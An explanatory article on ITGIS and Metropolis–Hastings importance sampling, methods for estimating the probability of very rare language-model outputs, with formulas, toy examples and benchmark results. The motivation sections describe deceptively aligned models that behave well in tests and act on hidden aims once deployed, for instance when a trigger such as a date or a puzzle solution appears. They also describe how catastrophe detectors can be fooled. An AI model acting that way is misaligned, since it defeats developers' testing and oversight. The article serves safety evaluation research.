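# ITGIS: Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling for rare language model outputs

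## Why estimate the probability of an output too rare to observe

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) estimates how often a language model gives a particular output when that output is too rare to turn up in ordinary random testing. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (October 2024), together with an alternative method that looks for inputs by a random walk. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mostly theoretical AI safety group, and Wu was a visiting researcher there.

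Wu and Hilton call the general problem low probability estimation. Take a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x). Take an input distribution D, meaning a precise rule for drawing inputs at random. And take a test C that returns 1 if an output has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when that probability is too small for random sampling to pick up. C can be an elaborate procedure. In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the paper, the example is "M writes buggy code": hand M's output to GPT-4, ask whether it contains bugs, and count the event as having happened if GPT-4 ends on YES.

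The experiments tackle something much smaller. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings of characters (often a word or part of one) from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is a raw score for that token as the next one. Chatbots usually convert the logits into probabilities and draw the next token at random. Wu and Hilton used deterministic decoding instead, under which the token with the highest logit always comes out. They then fixed a single target token t and tried to estimate

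Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D.

The input distribution D is also simple, because the token at each position is drawn independently of the tokens at every other position. One of the eight distributions draws English words and punctuation at roughly the frequencies of ordinary English text, which produces word salad.

Pr[M(x) = t] is the share of inputs, weighted by their probability under D, on which t gets the highest logit. The model is deterministic, so all the randomness is in the input. The probability that the model gives to t after a particular prompt is a different quantity, which you can compute from the logits in one run.

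A model saying "tree" is harmless, and a developer could block the word with a filter, as the Alignment Research Center concedes. This small problem is useful because its answer can be checked. The models had one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could find the near-true probabilities by brute force and compare every estimate with them.

### Where random sampling gives out

Naive sampling draws n inputs from D, runs the model on each, and reports the fraction that produced t. Wu and Hilton gave each method a budget equivalent to about 2^16 = 65,536 runs of the model, and picked target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. With that budget, a token with probability 10^-7 is expected to appear 65,536 × 10^-7 ≈ 0.0066 times, so about 99.3% of attempts give an estimate of zero. In the other 0.7%, the token almost always appears just once, which gives an estimate of 1/65,536,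 about 150 times the true probability. The estimates would average out to the true probability over enough repetitions, but any single estimate is too inaccurate to be useful.

| True probability | Expected hits in 65,536 draws | Chance of no hits | Draws needed for 100 expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 0.66 | 52% | 10^7 |
| 10^-7 | 0.0066 | 99.3% | 10^9 |
| 10^-9 | 0.000066 | 99.99% | 10^11 |

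The last column is included because a hundred hits reduce the typical error to around 10%, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of hits. The table also shows that naive sampling has close to a 50% chance of giving a non-zero estimate at 10^-5, so the remark in the Alignment Research Center's summary that it would "almost never" do so holds for most of this range but not for that end.

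Seeing no hits in 65,536 draws is decent evidence, at the usual 95% level, that the output's probability is below about 5 in 100,000, but we learn very little about how far below. Wu's undergraduate thesis at Harvard, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), gives the example of two events with probabilities 10^-10 and 10^-20. The sample average is almost always zero for both, though the first event is ten billion times more likely than the second.

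### Why one in a billion can matter

The simplest reason is that a widely used model may receive enough queries for even very rare outputs to occur. If an output has probability 10^-9 per query, a billion queries bring one expected occurrence and a 63% chance of at least one. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 10^-9 per message, that would mean two or three occurrences daily. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, in which a service that receives a million queries a day and produces a harmful output once in a million queries averages one harmful output a day. Parulekar and Liu (2026) write in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper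 Evaluation* that large-scale use can turn such events into "eventual certainties".

Training can miss very rare misbehaviour, because a developer can only correct behaviour that shows up. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a hundred million and sees ten million inputs in training. The misbehaviour has roughly a 10% chance of appearing at all during training. If the model then processes ten billion inputs after release, it is expected to misbehave a hundred times. That is tolerable for most faults, but ARC is concerned with behaviour so bad that a single occurrence is unacceptable. For such behaviour, the difference between training and deployment volume alone is enough to cause trouble.

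Inputs after release will differ from those in the test, contrary to what all of this arithmetic assumes. ARC's larger worry is that a change in the inputs can make a rare event common. Somebody may cause this on purpose by searching for a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around the model's safety training. It may also happen without an adversary, because a model can learn a goal that agrees with the intended one on every training input but differs from it on other inputs. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) calls such a change in inputs, known as distribution shift, the main reason to care about such tiny probabilities. On this view, a probability of 10^-9 on the test distribution matters mostly as a sign that the model can produce the behaviour.

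Deceptive alignment is an extreme case of this. A deceptively aligned model has aims its developers would reject, behaves well while its inputs look like training, and acts on those aims when its inputs look like deployment. Wu describes how such a model could search each input for clues, such as the dates on newspaper headlines or the kind of problem posed, and act exactly as a well-behaved model would unless the clues point to deployment. A perceptive enough model could pass every behavioural test until its release.

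Hilton's toy example is a model that infers the current year from its input. It does what its developers want if the year is before 2032, and something completely different otherwise. A tester could try to trigger the second behavior by changing the dates on some newspaper articles, but other details in the articles would no longer fit, and an intelligent model would probably detect the mismatch and keep doing what its developers want.

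### A catastrophe detector and a wide distribution

ARC proposes describing a family of inputs that might contain the one that triggers the behaviour, instead of searching for that input directly. In the 2032 case, the tester doesn't know who will be president that year, so Hilton suggests randomising the name and other details nobody can predict. Nearly every document this produces will be unconvincing, but if the distribution is broad enough, a small part of it should look like 2032 to the model. The problem then becomes estimating a very small probability.

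The Alignment Research Center requires an input distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could meet in deployment. A uniform distribution over all possible inputs is wide enough, but nearly all of its inputs are gibberish, and the dangerous ones may look nothing like the dangerous inputs that occur in practice. Mark Xu set out the theory behind the project in the Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024). He more usefully suggests treating a red team (people paid to make the model misbehave) as a distribution, since whatever procedure the team follows turns random choices into test inputs. Even if the team never succeeds, each attempt has some probability of success, and this is the probability to estimate.

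Estimating this probability also requires a way to decide which outputs count. Xu imagines an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x), and a catastrophe detector C that flags any action that would lead to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. He assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and that an assistant can be useful while almost never triggering C. He also assumes that it is practical to run C during training but not on every output after release. Otherwise developers could use C to screen outputs before users see them, and would not need the estimate. As an example of C, Wu suggests a weaker and more trustworthy model with an enormous amount of computing time to analyze each action's consequences.

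Given C and D, a developer could estimate Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for several candidate models and discard those with high estimates, or train a model directly to lower its estimate. Even a quite rough estimate can be useful. A deceptively aligned model that is very good at recognising tests will still sometimes mistake a test for real use and act catastrophically, so its rate of catastrophe, though tiny, should be far higher than a harmless model's. Xu aims to tell these two kinds of model apart, and an error of a factor of ten in either direction needn't prevent that.

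### False alarms, and what the plan takes for granted

One objection to using a distribution this wide is that even a harmless model will eventually emit almost anything if it is fed enough strange text, so every model gets a probability above zero. Wu and Hilton reply that the definition of catastrophe has to be so demanding that no model could meet it by accident. Xu explains that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by chance. A working plan for a weapon, for example, requires a long series of correct steps, which random errors don't produce.

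This seems right for catastrophes but is harder to believe of detectors. Xu points out that some inputs can make image classifiers give almost any answer, and that a detector built from a neural network may have the same weakness. If harmless models produce outputs that wrongly set off C more often than a deceptive model slips up, the estimate can't distinguish them, and such outputs are likely to turn up under a very wide distribution. The single-token experiments don't address this problem, because Wu and Hilton chose their target tokens at random and so measured accidental outputs.

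The detector C can also miss catastrophes. If it catches only one in a thousand, the estimate is a thousand times too low, but a deceptive model still scores higher than a harmless one. The scheme fails if there is a kind of catastrophe that C can never recognise and the model knows which kind it is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not know how to build a detector without these faults. Xu wrote that ARC had given the problem low priority because he thought the plan was more likely to fail for lack of good estimation methods. ARC's later *Competing with sampling* still describes an imperfect detector as one of the two obstacles that look hardest, along with the slowness of random sampling when catastrophes are rare.

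The plan also requires someone to specify the distribution. Xu describes a model that changes its behavior only when it receives one particular input, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that is expected to be solved one day. Testers can't learn how the model responds to that input unless they can produce it, or a distribution that gives it a realistic probability. When an audience member asked Hilton why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should represent the probability on an adversarial one, he answered that any kind of adversarial training faces the same difficulty, but added that he wasn't sure this was a very good answer.

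### Sampling from a different distribution on purpose

Even after D and the event are chosen, 99.3% of attempts return zero. Importance sampling is an old statistical remedy for this problem. It draws the inputs from another distribution, in which the event is common, and corrects for the difference between the two distributions.

Write p(x) for the probability of input x under D, and q(x) for its probability under the new distribution, the sampling distribution. Let h(x) be 1 if M(x) = t and 0 otherwise. The probability in question is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all inputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

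Pr[M(x) = t] = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, so we can estimate it by drawing n inputs from q, running the model on each, adding up the importance weight p(x)/q(x) for every input on which the model outputs t, and dividing by n. If q makes an input a thousand times more likely than p does, an output of t on that input adds a thousandth to the sum.

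The estimate is unbiased if q gives positive probability to every input that has positive probability under p, a condition Angell and colleagues state for their own version. If q rules out some of the inputs that produce t, the estimate omits their share of the probability, and the omission can't be detected from the result. The method also requires knowing p(x) for every sampled input, which is a stronger requirement than being able to sample from D. This is easy when tokens are independent, because p(x) is the product of the probabilities at each position.

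The accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on q. The ideal q would keep only the inputs that produce t, in the same proportions as under p. Every draw would then be a hit and every weight would equal the probability being estimated, so a single draw would be enough. But building that q requires already knowing that probability. A practical q has to make hits common without concentrating on a small subset of them because, as Hilton explains, hits outside that subset would then be drawn rarely and have enormous weights, making the estimate vary widely. ITGIS builds its q from the model's gradients, one token position at a time, but it still has to find inputs that produce t.

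If an event has probability 10^-7 under p and occurs in 10% of draws from q, the average weight of a hit must be 10^-6, since 0.1 × 10^-6 = 10^-7. The budget of 65,536 draws, which nearly always produced no hits under p, produces about 6,500 under q. If all the hits had equal weights, the estimate would typically be within about 1% of the truth.

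## How to run ITGIS, step by step

ITGIS requires the tokens at different positions to be independent under p, so p(x) is the product of one factor p_i(x_i) per position i. The sampling distribution q has the same form, with factors q_i(x_i). Ordinary prose doesn't meet the independence requirement, because "York" is far more likely after "New" than after most other words. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that independence is "a pretty restrictive choice", but the definition of ITGIS depends on it. Inputs can still contain fixed text, because a position that always holds the same token under p also holds it under q.

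### The two formulas

Wu and Hilton define each factor of q by

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i) / T).

Here s_i(x_i) is a score for having token x_i at position i, and T is a positive number, the temperature. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": you compute the right-hand side for every token in the vocabulary, then divide by the total so that the probabilities at position i add up to 1. The score is

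s_i(x_i) = E_{x′∼q} [∇_{x′} M_t(x′)]_{i, x_i},

which is the average, over inputs x′ drawn from q, of the gradient of the target logit M_t with respect to the one-hot input.

The one-hot input represents text as a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. An entry is 1 if that token is at that position and 0 otherwise. The model first multiplies this table by a matrix, which also works when the entries are fractions, so we can ask how fast the target logit rises as we add a little of token v at position i. That rate is the gradient's entry for row i and column v. Subtracting the entry for the token already at position i gives a linear estimate of how much the target logit would change if v replaced that token.

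One backward pass, the calculation that works back from the output to find gradients, gives these guesses for every possible replacement. For a 26-token input and the test models' 48,262-token vocabulary, that is about 1.25 million guesses. They can be wrong because the logit may not change linearly over a change as large as swapping a token. A token's effect also depends on its neighbours. Averaging over q rather than p helps a little with this, because the scores then describe each token's effect in the kind of input ITGIS will sample.

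The exponential comes from a trade-off between score and distance from p. Wu and Hilton note that this q maximises

(average score under q) − T · KL(q‖p).

KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over q of ln(q/p), and it is zero only when q equals p. You can check the claim by writing q* for the distribution in the first formula and Z for the total you divided by. The expression above then rearranges to T ln Z − T · KL(q‖q*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second lowers the value unless q = q*.

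T therefore sets the size of the penalty for moving q away from p. At a very high T, q is almost the same as p. As T approaches zero, q puts all its probability on the highest-scoring token at each position. Wu points out in the thesis that this T is unrelated to the temperature used to sample the model's output, which stays at zero.

### The loop

Computing s takes samples from q, and building q takes s. ITGIS gets round the circularity by starting with a useless s and improving the two in turn:

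1. Set every score to zero, which makes q equal to p.
2. Build q from the current scores.
3. Draw a batch of inputs from q, and run the model forwards and backwards on each.
4. Record the batch's importance sampling estimate, which is the total weight p(x)/q(x) of its hits divided by the batch size.
5. Average the gradients over the batch, and update the scores with a moving average of this result and those of earlier batches.
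6. Return to step 2. After the last batch, report the plain average of all the batch estimates.

The moving average is a weighted sum of the batch scores divided by the sum of the weights. The newest batch has weight 1, the one before it α = 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. Late in a run, the newest batch supplies about 10% of the score, and a batch's influence halves roughly every seven rounds. The smoothing helps because a low temperature magnifies noise. At T = 0.2, an error of 1 in a token's score multiplies its unnormalized probability by e^5, or about 148.

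Each input's weight must be computed with the q that produced the input. If you update the scores before computing the weights, the estimate is wrong. In the right order, every batch gives an unbiased estimate however bad the scores are, because the exponential is never zero and so q gives a positive probability to every input that p allows. Bad scores make the estimate less accurate, possibly much less. In code, it is safer to add the logarithms of p_i/q_i than to multiply probabilities, because the probability of a particular 26-token input can easily be below 10^-45, roughly the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold.

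Wu and Hilton used 65,536 samples, in 256 batches of 256. Each sample needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a run takes around three times as much compute as drawing the same number of naive samples. In Parulekar and Liu's re-run, ITGIS took on the order of a minute.

The larger drawback is that every target token needs its own run, because the scores for "tree" can't be used for "river". Naive sampling counts every output token in a single run. Wu and Hilton's brute-force reference took 2^32 draws, about 4.3 billion, for each model and input distribution. Running ITGIS on 256 target tokens takes far less computation, the equivalent of about 50 million forward passes, but running it on the whole vocabulary would take about 9.5 billion, more than brute force. ITGIS therefore suits people who already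 know which few outputs concern them.

### A worked example

This constructed example is simple enough to calculate by hand. An input has eight positions, each of which is A with probability 0.1 and otherwise B. Each A adds 2 to the target logit, which starts at 0, and the strongest rival token always has a logit of 15. Seven As bring the target logit only to 14, but eight bring it to 16. So the target appears only if all eight tokens are A, which has probability 0.1^8 = 10^-8.

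The first batch comes from p and will almost certainly contain no hits. It still supplies gradients, and since the logit here really is linear, they are exactly right after one batch: A scores 2 more than B at every position. With T = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of A by e^(2/0.5) = e^4 ≈ 54.6 before rescaling, which gives

q(A) = (0.1 × 54.6) / (0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9) ≈ 0.858.

All eight tokens are A in 0.858^8 ≈ 29.5% of draws. Every hit is the same input, so all hits have the same weight, 10^-8 / 0.295 ≈ 3.4 × 10^-8. A batch of 256 draws yields about 75 hits and a relative error of roughly 10%. Naive sampling would need about 10^10 draws to reach the same error.

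The error falls to about 0.6% over a full run. The first batch's estimate is nearly always zero, which lowers the average by another 0.4%. You could remove that shortfall by deciding in advance to leave out the first batch. Leaving out batches after seeing their estimates would introduce a bias.

The result depends heavily on T:

| T | Chance of A under q | Share of draws that hit | Weight of each hit | Expected hits in 65,536 draws |
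|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9996 | 99.7% | 1.0 × 10^-8 | 65,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.858 | 29.5% | 3.4 × 10^-8 | 19,300 |
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.17% | 5.9 × 10^-6 | 112 |
| 2 | 0.232 | 8.4 × 10^-6 | 0.0012 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.142 | 1.7 × 10^-7 | 0.060 | 0.011 |

At T = 5 the gradients are as accurate as before, but q depends on them so weakly that about 99% of runs return zero. In the remaining 1% or so, a single hit gives an estimate around 90 times too high. The lowest temperature does best in this table only because there is a single input to find.

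### Choosing the temperature

Wu and Hilton tuned T separately for each model and input distribution. They tried nine values from 0.2 to 5 on 100 easier tokens, with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, and kept the value that scored best. These tokens are convenient because naive sampling can measure their probabilities, and the same samples work for all 100. Parulekar and Liu tuned their own estimator on the same range because this doesn't require knowing the very rare probabilities in advance.

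You can't simply reuse one model's temperature T on another. Doubling all of a model's logits would leave its outputs unchanged but double the gradients, so T would have to double too.

For the four-layer model reading strings of hexadecimal characters (the "hex" distribution), the best T was 5.00, the top of the range, so a higher value might have been better still. The next highest for that model was 3.34, on a short patterned prompt called "icl". A more worrying possibility, though only an inference from the settings, is that the gradients were such a poor guide in these cases that mostly ignoring them worked better, since a high T keeps q close to p. Staying close to p does little harm on the tuning tokens, the most common of which would appear about 65 times in 65,536 draws from p itself, but it gives almost no chance of finding a token with probability 10^-8.

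The test results fit this reading. On Wu and Hilton's error measure, where lower is better, ITGIS did only slightly better than guessing the best single constant for every token. It scored 2.31 against 2.48 on four-layer hex, and 2.30 against 2.50 on four-layer icl. Parulekar and Liu reused those temperatures with a different error measure, and ITGIS had its two worst four-layer results on the same two distributions. If the best temperature in your own sweep is the highest one you tried, it is worth widening the sweep and then checking the hit rate on a few of the rare targets you care about.

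### How a run goes wrong

The most obvious failure is an estimate of exactly zero, which means that no sampled input produced the target. With naive sampling, a zero puts an upper limit on the probability because every sample comes from p. A zero from ITGIS is weaker evidence because only the first batch comes from p, and later batches come from a q that may have moved away from the inputs that produce the target.

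ITGIS can also return zeros because its scores concern only the target's own logit, while the target needs a higher logit than every other token. This cause is easy to miss because the average target logit still rises, so the run appears to be making progress. Take another constructed case with eight positions, in which A and D each have probability 0.1 and B has 0.8. Each A adds 2 to the target logit and 3 to a rival's, and each D adds 1 to the target logit only. The target starts at 0 and the rival at 7, so the target wins only when all eight tokens are D. ITGIS samples A more often because A has the larger gradient. At T = 0.5, the average target logit rises from 2.4 to 13.3, but the hit rate rises only from 10^-8 under naive sampling to about 1.5 × 10^-8.

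The sign to look for is a target logit that rises from batch to batch while the hits stay at zero. It also helps to record the margin, which is the target logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu use this margin as the score in their method, which searches the model's internal activations. Using the margin's gradient in the ITGIS formula would raise the hit rate in this example to about 0.26%, but this variant of ITGIS would need its own tuning.

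A run with many hits can also be unreliable if a few of them have much larger weights than the rest. Suppose 999 hits weigh 10^-8 each and one weighs 10^-5. That one input supplies half the estimate. The usual check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w runs over the weights of the hits. Here it is about 4, so the estimate is about as precise as one from four equally weighted hits, with a relative error of around 50%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compares estimators by effective sample size, hit rate and the share of runs that return zero. All three are easy to record for ITGIS.

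Large weights come from hits that q makes unlikely. Some occur early in a run, before the scores have had much effect, and others because q has narrowed to a few of the possible hits. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which trains a language model as the sampling distribution, attributes this narrowing to the optimisation, which can favour the cases that are easiest to find.

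In the worst case, nothing in the results shows that the estimate is wrong. In a last constructed example, each of eight positions is A with probability 0.1, C with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.8, and the target appears if all eight are A or all eight are C. The true probability is 2 × 10^-8. Suppose that A raises the target logit mainly when other positions are also A, and C mainly when other positions are also C. Chance differences in the early batches can then shift q towards one of them, say A. If A scores 2 more than the other tokens at T = 0.5, all-A inputs make up 29.5% of draws, as before, while an all-C input has a probability of about 3.7 × 10^-15. The run will almost certainly contain no all-C input, and it will return 10^-8, half the true probability.

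The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs is correct. With q fixed at this setting, about one run in four billion would include an all-C input. That input's weight would be about 2.7 million, so the run would estimate the probability at about 41, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Rare overestimates like this exactly make up for the missing half in the average, but a single run, or even a thousand, will give an answer that is too low.

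Hit rate and effective sample size don't reveal this problem, because both look excellent. Repeating the run may not reveal it either, because a second run that settles on C also returns 10^-8, and the agreement looks like confirmation. Hilton contrasts estimation, which has to cover the possible hits broadly, with adversarial training, which is concerned with an adversary who finds rare inputs in some particular way.

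The best check is to repeat the run with different random seeds and read the inputs that produced the target. If one run found only As and another only Cs, neither estimate is complete. You can combine the runs by drawing half of a new sample from each run's final q and weighting every input x by p(x) divided by the average of the two q(x) values. Both kinds of hit then get a moderate weight. This only covers triggers that at least one run has found.

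## Metropolis–Hastings sampling and how to choose between the two

ITGIS gives each position its own distribution, so it can make a token more common but can't make two tokens more likely to match. This matters when the output depends on how tokens combine, as in the Alignment Research Center's example of a target logit that is high only when the last two input tokens are the same.

ITGIS can fail badly here, as a constructed example shows. An input has six positions, grouped into three pairs, and each position holds one of 1,000 equally likely symbols. The target logit starts at 0 and gains 6.907 for every pair whose symbols match, while the strongest rival always has a logit of 15. Two matches bring the target logit to 13.8 and three bring it to 20.7, so the model outputs the target only when all three pairs match, which has probability 0.001^3 = 10^-9.

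The gradient is informative for any single input. If the second position holds symbol 417, the gradient at the first position is 6.907 for symbol 417 and zero for the rest. But ITGIS averages the gradient over many inputs, and the second position holds every symbol equally often across them, so all 1,000 symbols get the same score of 0.0069 and q equals p. Chance differences within a batch of 256 hardly matter at T = 1, because a symbol that appears once at one position gets a score of 0.027 at the other, which raises its probability there by less than 3%. About one run in 15,000 would find a hit, which is no better than naive sampling.

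A lower temperature wouldn't fix this. Two independent positions can match half the time only if a single symbol makes up at least half the draws at each. In the extreme case, q always draws one particular symbol for each pair. Every draw then produces the target, but the run covers only one of the 10^9 inputs that do, so the estimate is about 10^-18.

### Sampling whole inputs by a random walk

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the input as a whole:

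q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x) / T).

In the example, at T = 1, each match multiplies an input's weight under q by e^6.907, or about 999. Under p, a pair is 999 times more likely to differ than to match, so under q the two are equally likely, and all three pairs match in one draw out of eight on average. The 10^9 matching inputs share this 1/8 probability equally, so each has q(x) = 1.25 × 10^-10. Each also has p(x) = 10^-18, so each hit has an importance weight of p(x)/q(x) = 8 × 10^-9. With 65,536 independent draws, we expect 8,192 hits and an error of about 1%.

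The difficulty is drawing from q. Turning the formula into probabilities requires its total over every possible input, and there are 10^18 of them even in this toy case. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard tool in statistics, avoids the total by taking a random walk through the inputs that changes at most one token per step. In MHIS it works like this:

1. Draw a starting input x from p.
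2. Pick a position i at random.
3. Compute the gradient g of the target logit at that position, and draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to p_i(v) · exp(g_v / T). Call the altered input x′.
4. Compute r = q(x′)φ(x|x′) / (q(x)φ(x′|x)), where φ(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Move to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. Otherwise stay at x.
5. Record the current input, even if it hasn't changed, and return to step 2.
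6. At the end, throw away the inputs from an opening stretch called the burn-in, during which the walk still depends on where it started.

The unknown total cancels in step 4 because r contains only the ratio of two q values. The rest of r is easy to compute from a forward and a backward pass at each of x and x′.

Suppose the walk picks the first position, which holds symbol 12, while its partner holds 417. The gradient favours 417 by a factor of 999, so the walk proposes 417 half the time, whereas a walk that picked symbols at random would propose it once in a thousand steps. The altered input is 999 times more probable under q, but the walk is also 999 times more likely to propose this change than to propose undoing it. The two factors cancel, so r equals 1 and the walk accepts the change. In a real model, the gradient only estimates the effect of a swap. If the swap left the logit unchanged,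 and the gradients at both inputs were as before, r would be about 1/999 and the walk would almost always reject the swap.

Unlike ITGIS, MHIS never averages the gradient, so it keeps the information that the partner holds 417. Wu and Hilton adapted its proposal from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreak prompts. An earlier paper on gradient-guided sampling of discrete data, *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021), uses the gradient to decide which position to change, because many positions would almost certainly keep their value if chosen. MHIS uses the gradient only to pick the token, not the position, so it may use many steps on positions that have little effect on the target.

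### The weight, and a misprint to avoid

Each hit still needs its weight p(x)/q(x), and this does require the total, or normalising constant, Z. Since q(x) = p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z, the weight is

p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M_t(x) / T).

MHIS estimates Z as 1 divided by the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over the samples it already has. The final estimate is the sum of the hits' weights divided by the number of samples.

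The last line of the MHIS pseudocode, Algorithm 2 in Wu and Hilton's paper, inverts the importance weight, which will mislead anyone who implements the method from it. Wu's thesis reprints the same algorithm. The line averages exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z over the hits, while the accompanying text correctly gives the weight as p(x)/q(x). In the matching-pairs example, the printed line would give each hit a weight of 125 million and return a probability estimate of about 16 million.

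Substituting the estimate of Z into the correct formula gives a simpler expression:

estimate = (sum of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over the hits) / (sum of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over all samples).

This estimate always lies between 0 and 1, but it's accurate only if the samples include enough ordinary inputs, because inputs with low target logits dominate the denominator. If the temperature in the example is halved to T = 0.5, each match multiplies the weight by about a million. Then 99.7% of draws from q are hits, but inputs with no matching pair, which make up 99.7% of p, appear only about once in a billion draws. Without them the denominator is far too small, and a typical run returns about 3 × 10^-4, over 300,000 times too high.

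ITGIS can't make this error because it computes q(x) directly. A hit rate near 100% is still a warning sign, because q may have narrowed to a few of the inputs that produce the target, which typically makes the estimate too low. Wu reports that how Z was estimated mattered little in practice, since most of the error came from other steps. That result is for tuned temperatures, and the example suggests it may not hold at others.

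### When the walk is too slow

For each target token, Wu and Hilton ran 32 independent walks of 3,072 steps and discarded the first 1,024 steps of each as burn-in. The walks produced 98,304 samples in total, and 65,536 remained after burn-in, the same number that ITGIS uses. On a 26-token input, each walk selects each position about 40 times during burn-in and 80 times afterwards.

These samples are less informative than 65,536 independent draws because neighbouring ones differ in at most one token. They also follow q only once the walk has "mixed", meaning that its position no longer depends on where it started, and 1,024 steps may not be enough for that. In the earlier example, the target appears when eight tokens are all A or all C. A walk can get from one group to the other only through combinations of A and C. If these have low target logits, q makes them rare and the walk may never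 cross. The share of samples in each group then depends on where the 32 walks started.

Comparing the walks is a quick way to check whether they have mixed. If some hit the target constantly and others never do, they haven't mixed, and the pooled hit rate is unreliable. Agreement between the walks is weaker evidence that they have mixed, because all 32 may have missed the same group of inputs.

In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to reduce the computation the walk needs. Their variant screens each proposal with a light gradient-based test and discards the poor ones before running the model on them. This cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model with comparable accuracy. On GPT-2, both the original method and the variant gave estimates far below the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect this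 is because the walk rarely visits the rare region within the budget.

MHIS also shares a weakness with ITGIS. Its q gives more weight to inputs with a high target logit, even when another token's logit is higher.

### The 2024 benchmark

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on their one-, two- and four-layer models, trained on web text and Python code. For each model and each of the eight input distributions, they randomly picked 256 target tokens with brute-force probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, so they used all of those tokens. To avoid tailoring the methods to the test, they developed the methods on four of the distributions and ran them on the other four only after finalizing them.

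The brute-force probabilities are themselves estimates. Parulekar and Liu point out that, at a probability of 10^-9, the 2^32 samples used to compute them are expected to contain only about four hits, which means a relative error of about 48%.

Scoring takes some care when the true values span four orders of magnitude. With squared error, a 10% error on a token of probability 10^-5 would count about a hundred times as much as a hundredfold overestimate of a token of probability 10^-9. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead:

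loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

In this formula p is the true probability and q the estimate, not the two distributions. The loss depends only on their ratio and is 0 for a perfect estimate. It is 1.40 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.70 for one ten times too low. At a factor of a hundred, the losses are 3.6 and 94. The Alignment Research Center's summary swaps the meanings of p and q, which would penalise overestimates more heavily, so the version here is the one to use. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the true probability minimises their expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about it.

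An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and both methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate x through a fitted curve, ax^c + b, before scoring it. The constants a and c shift and stretch the estimates on a logarithmic scale, and b replaces the zeros with a small positive number. They fitted the constants separately for each method and distribution, using the true probabilities, and scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

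Nearly all of naive sampling's estimates are zero, so after this fit it is roughly equivalent to predicting one constant for every token. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^-9 to 10^-5, the best constant would be about 1.1 × 10^-6, with a loss of 2.4. A method that scores near 2.5 therefore gives almost no information about which tokens are rarer than others.

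| Inputs | 1 layer: ITGIS / MHIS | 2 layers: ITGIS / MHIS | 4 layers: ITGIS / MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| hex (hexadecimal characters) | 2.05 / 1.40 | 2.67 / 1.50 | 2.31 / 2.08 |
| camel (capitalised word pieces from Python code) | 1.20 / 2.02 | 1.92 / 2.06 | 2.09 / 2.30 |
| colon (Python tokens, ending in a colon) | 1.22 / 1.03 | 2.30 / 1.90 | 2.13 / 1.17 |
| if (Python tokens, starting with "if") | 1.09 / 1.45 | 1.03 / 1.25 | 1.84 / 0.93 |
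| caps ("He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals) | 1.48 / 2.40 | 1.93 / 1.70 | 2.05 / 1.30 |
| english (English words) | 1.45 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 1.45 | 0.99 / 1.31 |
| spanish (Spanish words and word pieces) | 1.64 / 2.15 | 1.10 / 2.31 | 1.66 / 2.19 |
| icl ("A for American R for Return" and so on) | 0.80 / 1.23 | 1.64 / 1.05 | 2.30 / 0.55 |
| Average | 1.37 / 1.55 | 1.70 / 1.65 | 1.92 / 1.48 |
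| Best constant guess, average | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

On average, ITGIS does better on the one-layer model and MHIS does better on the four-layer model, and the two perform almost equally on the two-layer model. Most of this change comes from ITGIS getting worse as the models get deeper, while MHIS stays roughly level.

Wu also scored both methods by squared error on a logarithmic scale, which is easier to interpret, and found the same pattern. On the four-layer model, these scores correspond to a typical error of a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 7 for ITGIS and 14 for the best constant. On the one-layer model, the typical error is a factor of about 4 for ITGIS and 6 for MHIS.

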